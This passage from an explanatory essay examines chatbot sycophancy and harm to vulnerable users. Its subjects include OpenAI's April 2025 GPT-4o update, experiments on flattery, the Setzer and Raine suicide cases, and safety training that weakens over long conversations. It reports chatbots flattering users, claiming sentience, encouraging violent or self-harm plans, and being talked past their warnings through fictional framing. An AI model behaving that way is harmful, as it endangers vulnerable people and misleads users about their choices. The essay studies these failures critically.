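Nobody in this example decided to reward flattery, and the primary signal always scores the candid reply higher. The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the weight on approval starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose raising it by 0.1. Each team tests its own change at a weight of 0.3 and finds that the candid reply still earns more reward. When the company combines the changes, the weight reaches 0.4 and the flattering reply starts to earn more.

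Real training involves more than two signals, and the memory and data changes may have worked in some other way. Still, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the employees who examined the update afterwards reached a similar conclusion, that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

### The tests and the decision to launch

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts in areas such as maths, coding and personality. The April update generally did well on them. The company also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users and replies to high-stakes questions on topics like suicide and health. A model could pass all of these evaluations and still tell a well-meaning person that a bad plan was brilliant.

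None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Unlike Meta in the Billie case, OpenAI had the relevant rule, but it did not measure whether a new model was breaking it.

The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good test results, and a week later it called this "the wrong call".

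Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who came back to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Engineers had made many versions of the update and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees. OpenAI's explanations barely touch on return rates, referring only to "usage patterns" among the things it measures in these tests.

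On the available evidence, thumbs-up clicks influenced the model's training, while return visits influenced only which finished version OpenAI picked. But picking the version that brings people back most often also pushes a product towards whatever brings them back. If users returned more often to one candidate because it was more flattering, the selection would have favoured flattery even with a perfect reward signal in training.

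The two accounts also differ about the testers. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. It is unclear from either account whether the people who approved the launch had read the channel.

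### The rollback

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said users again had a version with "more balanced behavior".

The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too "sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the chatbot's maths, science and coding. The company could therefore truthfully call GG more balanced than HH while knowing that it still flattered people.

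The April update, HH, was public for only a few days before OpenAI withdrew it, so it cannot explain why some users spent weeks or months of that spring and summer in deepening delusions. Altman and other leaders had begun receiving strange emails in March, before HH existed, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. HH was the most obvious case of a problem that began earlier and lasted at least until August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default.

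### What flattery does to people's judgement

The most direct evidence of how sycophantic advice affects the people who get it comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts where the community had said yes. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. The Decoder gives an example in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

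Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or sided with the Reddit verdict. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows the average effect of the sycophantic replies.

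| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. A friendlier tone did not change the effect on their judgement. Telling them that the reply came from an AI did not change it either, so labelling a chatbot as an AI probably offers little protection against its flattery.

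In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences between the groups therefore combine the effects of approval and disapproval, and the experiments can't show whether a person would have been better off not consulting a chatbot at all.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a comparison with no chat, and their result was more reassuring. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to divide savings between a safe account and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions with an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, discussed others with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic,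 and had no chat about the rest.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together after chatting with it, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap that existed without a chat. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the two groups to end up further apart, as they should have if people simply absorbed what the chatbot said. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% supporting considerations, left the gap about the same as with no chat.

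Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the arguments the chatbot did raise against them, and allowed for its usual bias. That is plausible for a decision about savings, where a chatbot can supply facts and most people have little pride at stake. In a quarrel, the chatbot has heard only one side, and the person asking usually wants to have been right. Both studies may therefore be correct about the situations they examined, but the situation Cheng and colleagues studied is closer to the personal advice that worried OpenAI.

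Whether users see contrary evidence also seems to matter. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Participants given sycophantic answers, which supplied examples that fitted whatever rule they had guessed, discovered the true rule less often and grew more confident. Random examples of the true rule worked better because some of them violated people's expectations. A chatbot can thus mislead someone through its choice of examples, even if everything it says is true.

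People may not be able to correct for this fully even when they know about it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulation of perfectly rational users who become more and more certain of something false as they talk to a chatbot. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled in this way much less often, but some still did. The simulation can't show how often real people would spiral.

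### Why a preference test can approve a harmful product

OpenAI's A/B test found that people liked HH, and they probably did. The mistake was treating this as evidence that HH was good for them. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan sees one reply, or perhaps two side by side, and can't yet know which would save them money. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, much of the harm would fall on a friend or relative who never gets an apology and can't rate the chatbot's reply.

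The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it included those same clicks among the test's measures. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-up by flattering people would therefore do well on the test. The testers who felt that something was off were using a different standard, so their doubts were more informative than their small number suggests.

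Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000 (another invented figure). A test on 20,000 people would include about two of them, too few to noticeably change the average. If the update reached all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, it would seriously harm 50,000. These cases could even count as successes if the test measured return visits, because someone who believes a chatbot is revealing the secrets of the universe will come back every day.

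People do not always want more flattery, however. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar with GPT-5.4-mini. They wrote system prompts for an objective, a mildly sycophantic and a strongly sycophantic persona, and left a fourth version of the model without special instructions. About 400 participants each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get comments on two emails they had written.

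People rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the ordinary model. Yet when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective persona answered accurately 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic persona. Judging by these studies, a company that relied on user ratings would have little reason to make an ordinary chatbot either much more sycophantic or less so.

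This may be why HH won an A/B test and then provoked a backlash. The most vocal users hated it within two days. They may have differed from typical users, or noticed the pattern only after many replies. OpenAI said that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Whether it was an honest mistake

A defender of OpenAI could say that this was a measurement error any company might make. Nobody there set out to build a chatbot that flatters users, and the company had instructed its model not to. OpenAI gave a bit too much influence to a signal that is often useful, and it checked the result in the usual ways. When the problem became clear, it withdrew the update within days and publicly explained what had gone wrong in detail that few companies provide.

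Much of this reply is fair, but it works better for the training than for the launch. Nothing in the Times investigation suggests that anyone wanted ChatGPT to flatter people, and a reward signal that turns out to favour flattery is a measurement mistake. But OpenAI decided to launch after some expert testers had objected, when it could have waited and looked into what was bothering them. The sociotechnical argument is about this sort of choice, since it concerned how the chatbot should behave and the company had a workable alternative.

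Researchers had already identified the risk. One wrote about "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had worried in 2020 about vulnerable people who relied on a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

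OpenAI removed HH in days but only partly corrected the problem, because it left hundreds of millions of people with GG, which it also knew was too flattering. It accepted that sycophancy in exchange for better maths, science and coding, so faulty measurement does not explain the decision to keep GG.

### What OpenAI changed and how models score now

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try updates early and announce even subtle changes. The promise to let qualitative doubts stop a launch is the most relevant, because OpenAI launched the April update despite such doubts. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the company keeps this promise, since the public rarely hears about updates that a company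 decides not to release.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. This is some evidence that better training can reduce the problem, but OpenAI was also adding features such as reminders to take breaks, so the new model's own effect is hard to isolate. Some users found GPT-5 cold and compared the change to losing a friend. Altman gave way to them within about two months, and customers could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI also had an internal "Code Orange" over competition that October.

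Current models are still sycophantic on researchers' tests. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages, each with a decision and the way the user was leaning, to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend in either direction since 2024. They counted arguments only in first replies, mostly about economic decisions, so they could have missed progress on cruder flattery or in long personal conversations. In another test, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% of the time with the objective prompt. A few sentences in a system prompt can evidently reduce agreement a good deal, though people like the result somewhat less.

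In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec. The company instructs the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and to approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). One passage comes close to describing what happened with HH. OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not fully anticipate (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It says the model should consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think, for instance before sending an angry email.

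OpenAI also cautions that it would be paternalistic for a model to privately decide what someone "really" wants, so the model should raise such considerations and let the user decide. This is a sensible answer to the worry that a less flattering chatbot would have to be bossy, but it is hard to turn into a reward signal. People can click a button to show that they liked a reply, but it may take months to learn whether they would endorse it on reflection.

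OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The company already had a written rule against sycophancy in April 2025, but it had no test of whether the model followed it. It has since built a broader set of tests for this purpose, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

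## What happens between chatbots and vulnerable users in long conversations

The experiments on flattery lasted minutes, but some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months. Over that time it can become a confidant or a romantic partner, and a safeguard that worked in the first week may fail in the tenth. The best-known cases are those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide. Their families have published some of the messages, which are much better evidence than the families' allegations about why the companies designed their products as they did.

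### The Setzer and Raine cases

Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters and imitations of real people. Milne's case brief on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes characters that wrote the way people do on messaging apps, and an app rated for ages 12 and over. Setzer downloaded it in April 2023, at 14. One of the characters he talked to imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Setzer died in February 2024.

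In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about her son's last messages with a chatbot. He asked what it would think if he could "come home" to it right now, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." He died soon afterwards. The exchange would be ordinary in a romantic role-play, but by Garcia's account he had already confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, and a person who remembered that would have heard a possible reference to suicide in his question. She says the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to someone who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

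Garcia's claims about the company's intentions are harder to verify. The family's lawsuit alleged that Character.AI programmed its chatbots to pose as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Garcia also believes that the company made its characters possessive to keep children away from real relationships. The case settled in January 2026, so neither claim was tested at trial. When she testified, Garcia had not seen all of her son's final messages, because the company said they were trade secrets.

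Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. He died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents discovered the conversations only when they looked through his phone after his death, according to WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*. Fortune (2025) reported that his father described a "homework helper" that became a confidant and then a "suicide coach".

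The chat logs show that Adam Raine discussed suicide with ChatGPT over several months, which OpenAI does not dispute. His parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful information, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him with a note. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), says in *Written Testimony* that it coached Adam towards suicide for months. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that he got past its warnings by claiming to be writing a character.

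Both accounts could accurately describe the same logs. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line one day and help him hide his distress on another, and counting the referrals doesn't show what it said the rest of the time. No one can determine from the logs or the lawsuit whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT.

### How product features act on a user over time

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines such relationships in more detail, using the logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many belonged to a support group, and journalists had covered some of them. The logs held 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 behaviours. In a sample they also labelled themselves,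 the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, so percentages based on its labels are approximate. For messages about suicide or violence, the researchers checked every label by hand.

A human-like persona gives the user someone to have a relationship with. On Character.AI the persona is the product, but these logs show that one can also develop in a general assistant. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and in all but one of the 19 logs. Users often helped create the persona. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. OpenAI didn't have to write a romantic character for this to happen, because a model that adapts to its user can take on that role when the user offers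 it.

Memory turns separate conversations into one continuous relationship, because the user does not have to explain everything again. Some people in the logs wanted this so much that they created their own form of memory. One asked the chatbot for a ritual text to preserve its personality, then pasted the text into successive new conversations, refining it along the way. Several feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and one came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide. Memory could also make a product safer by keeping a record that a user has been suicidal. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

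Chatbots are also available at night, when friends and therapists are asleep. Psychiatrists often explain psychosis as the result of stress acting on an existing vulnerability. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that, on this model, constant availability could raise the risk by disrupting people's sleep and drawing them away from company. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. But he had already been diagnosed with psychosis and believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His chatbot use may have been a symptom, a cause of his slow recovery, or both.

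Many chatbot replies end by inviting the user to continue. When a user in the logs wondered whether an inability to feel stillness might stop an AI from being sentient, the chatbot called the idea "a huge potential angle" for research and offered to explore it further. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages at a similar point. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations. These correlations don't show that such messages prolong conversations, since someone who is deeply involved will both write romantic messages and keep writing.

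OpenAI says that it does not aim to hold people's attention, and ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. However, The Decoder describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that included "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. This is a worrying way to think about a product that lonely people use, even if the company does not intend to isolate anyone.

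These features probably do the most damage in combination. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and hallucinations. For instance, a user who suspects that his neighbours are watching him might mention it to a chatbot that treats the suspicion as reasonable and adds a plausible detail. He might then begin the next evening's conversation with the more elaborate version. The paper describes this mechanism as provisional, but it fits the logs, in which users and chatbots built up theories together over hundreds of messages.

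### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users with sympathy, refuse to give them instructions for self-harm and suggest a crisis line. Four months after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that these safeguards worked better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

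This probably happens because a model generates each reply to fit the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Its first reply depends mostly on its training and the system prompt. After 300 messages of intimate role-play, suddenly switching to the tone of a crisis worker fits the conversation badly, because the conversation contains many examples of the model behaving differently.

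In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on 589 excerpts, typically about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave a model each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and had another model judge whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. They then repeated the test with more of the original conversation included before the excerpt.

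When users expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time when the chatbot was given only the excerpt, and 41.1% of the time when it was also given 350 earlier messages. The final message was the same in both conditions, so the earlier messages caused the difference.

The researchers also checked whether the models were just copying bad behaviour from earlier replies. After accounting for how often the same behaviour had already occurred, they found that each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of expressions of a personal bond by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. Copying therefore does not fully explain these changes, though some of the effect may come from the additional text written by the user.

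### Why testing single replies misses this

A chatbot can get an excellent score when its developer tests one reply at a time and still be dangerous. Suppose it handles each risky turn well 99% of the time and the turns are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* risky turns is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 87% for 200 turns.

| Turns handled well | At least one failure in 10 turns | In 50 turns | In 200 turns |
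|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

In real conversations, one failure makes the next more likely. A chatbot that has once agreed to treat a user's suicidal plans as fiction, for example, is likely to stay in the story. This concentrates failures in fewer conversations. If 99% of replies are still good and each conversation has 200 turns, then in the most extreme case one conversation in 100 would contain 200 bad replies and the other 99 would contain none.

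Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. If the failure rate were 1% for the first 100 turns and then rose to 3%, the chance of at least one failure would reach 98%. A user who gets a refusal can also rephrase the request until it works, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did, and can reuse the successful wording the next day. The 87% figure shows how poorly a score for single replies predicts failure over a whole conversation. It is not an estimate for any real chatbot, whose figure could be higher or lower.

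A user can also come to harm without the chatbot ever giving an unsafe reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that may develop this way. It proposes that evaluators follow how a person changes over days or weeks, as well as judging how the conversation ends. A tester who read one friendly message sent at midnight would find nothing wrong with it, though the user might have been awake until four every night that month.

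### What the heaviest users reported

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two connected studies of ordinary users in 2025. For the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them, to look for signs such as loneliness or affection. They also surveyed people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, and 2,333 came from a random sample of voice mode users.

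Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In a survey, power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend and to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality. The survey included only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and someone in the middle of a crisis might well have closed it.

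In the second study, a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

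People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less with other people. These results adjust for how lonely, dependent or sociable each person was at the first measurement. The associations were statistically clear but small. The regression coefficient for daily use was 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5.

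Fang and colleagues set a five-minute minimum but let participants choose how much longer to use the chatbot, so this part of the study is observational. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from about 1 minute to almost 28. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it can't account for what happened during the month. Someone who lost a job or a partner in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of that loss.

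A company can evidently make people stay longer by changing how a chatbot sounds and responds. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Because people were assigned to versions at random, the version very probably caused the difference.

The engaging voice did not necessarily harm them. When the researchers compared people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, those using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, although the advantage shrank with heavy use. This comparison is not fully random either, because the version affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time can distort the result. Still, it does not support the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot is always worse for people. The topics also had mixed effects, since personal conversations went with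 slightly more loneliness but less dependence.

On average, participants became a little less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or the change of season could explain both changes. The trial is also weak evidence about cases like those of Setzer and Raine, because the participants were adults with an average age of about 40 and most used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day.

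### What chat logs and clinical records add

The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues collected come from the group that the trial could not reach. These users sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The users also sent 82 messages about violence towards others. Moore and colleagues mostly report that the chatbot encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of these cases, but in one passage they give the figure as 17%.

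Acknowledging someone's despair is good practice, so the first of the figures on suicide is not alarming. The chatbots' failure to discourage self-harm in more than two-fifths of cases is more serious, although a good reply need not repeat a hotline number after every message. Encouraging harm is hard to defend in any context. One man threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted revenge after that, seek it with her at his side.

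All of these people had reported harm. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. We can see from the logs what the chatbots wrote to people who were becoming unwell, but not how often this happens or whether those people would have become unwell anyway.

Clinical records cover many patients but contain little about their conversations with chatbots. Danish researchers searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found matches for 126 patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the notes of 38 of these patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38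 cases.

The search found 38 patients in nearly 54,000 whom chatbots may have harmed, but it may have missed others, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and may have described one without using either search term. The 38 cases are also unproven, since a note that a patient's delusions involve ChatGPT does not establish that ChatGPT caused them. The same search found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their illness or to feel less alone.

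### Whether chatbots cause the distress

People may turn to chatbots because they are already distressed. A man who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night might be just as lonely without it, and someone who is developing psychosis will often build the technology of the day into a delusion. A classic psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, chatbots appear in the records of people in crisis because people in crisis use them, much as they use telephones.

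None of the evidence so far rules this out. The trial did not assign people to heavy use, the logs have no comparison group, and the Danish researchers stress that they could not know what would have happened without a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that reports of "AI-associated psychosis" can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen the condition. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

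The number of people involved strengthens the objection. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, pairs this estimate with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people. It gave the same percentage for users with heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This group partly overlaps with the other two, so the three estimates cannot be added together.

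These are rough estimates of rare events, and classification errors distort an estimate more when the event is rare. In an invented example, 4 in every 10,000 users have signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's classifier detects 3 of them. If it also wrongly flags 4 of the other 9,996, it flags 7 people in total, or 0.07%. Four of those 7 people have no signs of either condition, and the classifier has missed 1 of the 4 who do. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

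Even if the count of 560,000 were exact, it would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because any product with 800 million users will have many who experience psychosis or mania. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how many of its users would have shown these signs without it. OpenAI's published percentage would be the same whether that number were 560,000, meaning ChatGPT caused no cases overall, or 500,000, meaning it caused a net 60,000.

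For the same reason, the low percentage does not show that ChatGPT is harmless. Severely ill people may be less likely to use ChatGPT, so psychosis could be rarer among its users than in the general population even if the chatbot harmed some of them. The estimate also counts people who show signs in a given week, but does not measure whether they got better or worse after they began talking to the chatbot.

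OpenAI's figures are better evidence that a company can foresee vulnerable users than that it harms them. A company that expects several hundred thousand such people every week has to decide how its product should respond to them, whatever made them ill. The sociotechnical thesis counts a user's existing illness among the conditions on which harm depends, so it can hold even if the chatbot is not the main cause. But it does require that a different design would have made some of these people safer, which is still largely untested.

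Companies could find out by running A/B tests of new safeguards and comparing later signs of crisis in the two groups. They would not have to assign anyone to a chatbot they believe is harmful. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, along with borderline cases that ended well. The borderline cases would provide some of the comparison missing from the 19 logs Moore and colleagues studied.

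### Evidence of benefit

Some people feel better after talking to a chatbot. In one randomised trial, American adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used a generative AI chatbot designed for therapy, and their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. Other studies that Fang and colleagues cite found that chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term, and one suggested they had a role in preventing suicide.

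The therapy trial is stronger evidence of cause than the logs or clinical records because it assigned the chatbot at random. But its designers built that chatbot for treatment, and doing better than a waiting list is easy. The result does not carry over to a flirtatious character or a general assistant that no longer follows its safety training after 300 messages. It is still evidence against a policy of ending every conversation at the first sign of distress, which could deprive people of support when they have nobody else to talk to.

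### How newer models respond

OpenAI reported large improvements in October 2025, after more than 170 clinicians helped it define and assess good replies. On difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, up from 27% for the version released that August. The score for suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%, and for emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. Clinicians judged 39% to 52% fewer of its replies undesirable than GPT-4o's, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

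The company also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. It did not explain whether this meant 95% of conversations or 95% of replies. If it meant replies, a 95% rate would give about a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten replies, assuming failures were independent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates that May, designed to detect subtle signs of risk as they emerge over time.

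DelusionEval, an outside check, shows real but uneven progress. The table shows how often replies displayed each kind of behaviour. The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so that chatbot's rates are high by design.

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Expressions of a personal bond | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
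| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots and 5.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. Every model received the same conversations, so the users' vulnerability can't explain these differences. Developers can therefore change how a chatbot responds to vulnerable users. The test can't show whether those users would have fared better, because they never saw the new replies. Each reply went to a judge, and the users' next messages stayed as they were in the original logs.

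Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no statistically clear difference. One Qwen model's written reasoning suggests why thinking longer may not help. It contained a reminder not to claim sentience "in a scientific sense", followed by the conclusion that within the story the model was alive through the user's love.

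The table also shows that GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, behaved much better when the researchers tested it again. Some improvement was inevitable because they had picked out its worst moments. But the people in the logs had mostly used ChatGPT, with its system prompt and memory of earlier conversations, and the researchers tested the model without either. Moore and colleagues think these missing parts may explain some of the difference. If so, their test understates how badly real products behave.

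## How the organisation around a chatbot contributes to harm

Besides giving a model a system prompt and a memory, the organisation running a chatbot decides whether human staff back it up, which responses its trainers should accept, where its output appears and whom staff tell when they see something alarming. In five well-documented cases, decisions like these did much to make an output dangerous or to leave a danger unaddressed. The model was much more at fault in some of these cases than in others. New York City's chatbot got the law wrong, for instance, whereas OpenAI's software correctly flagged a user who went on to kill eight people.

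### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

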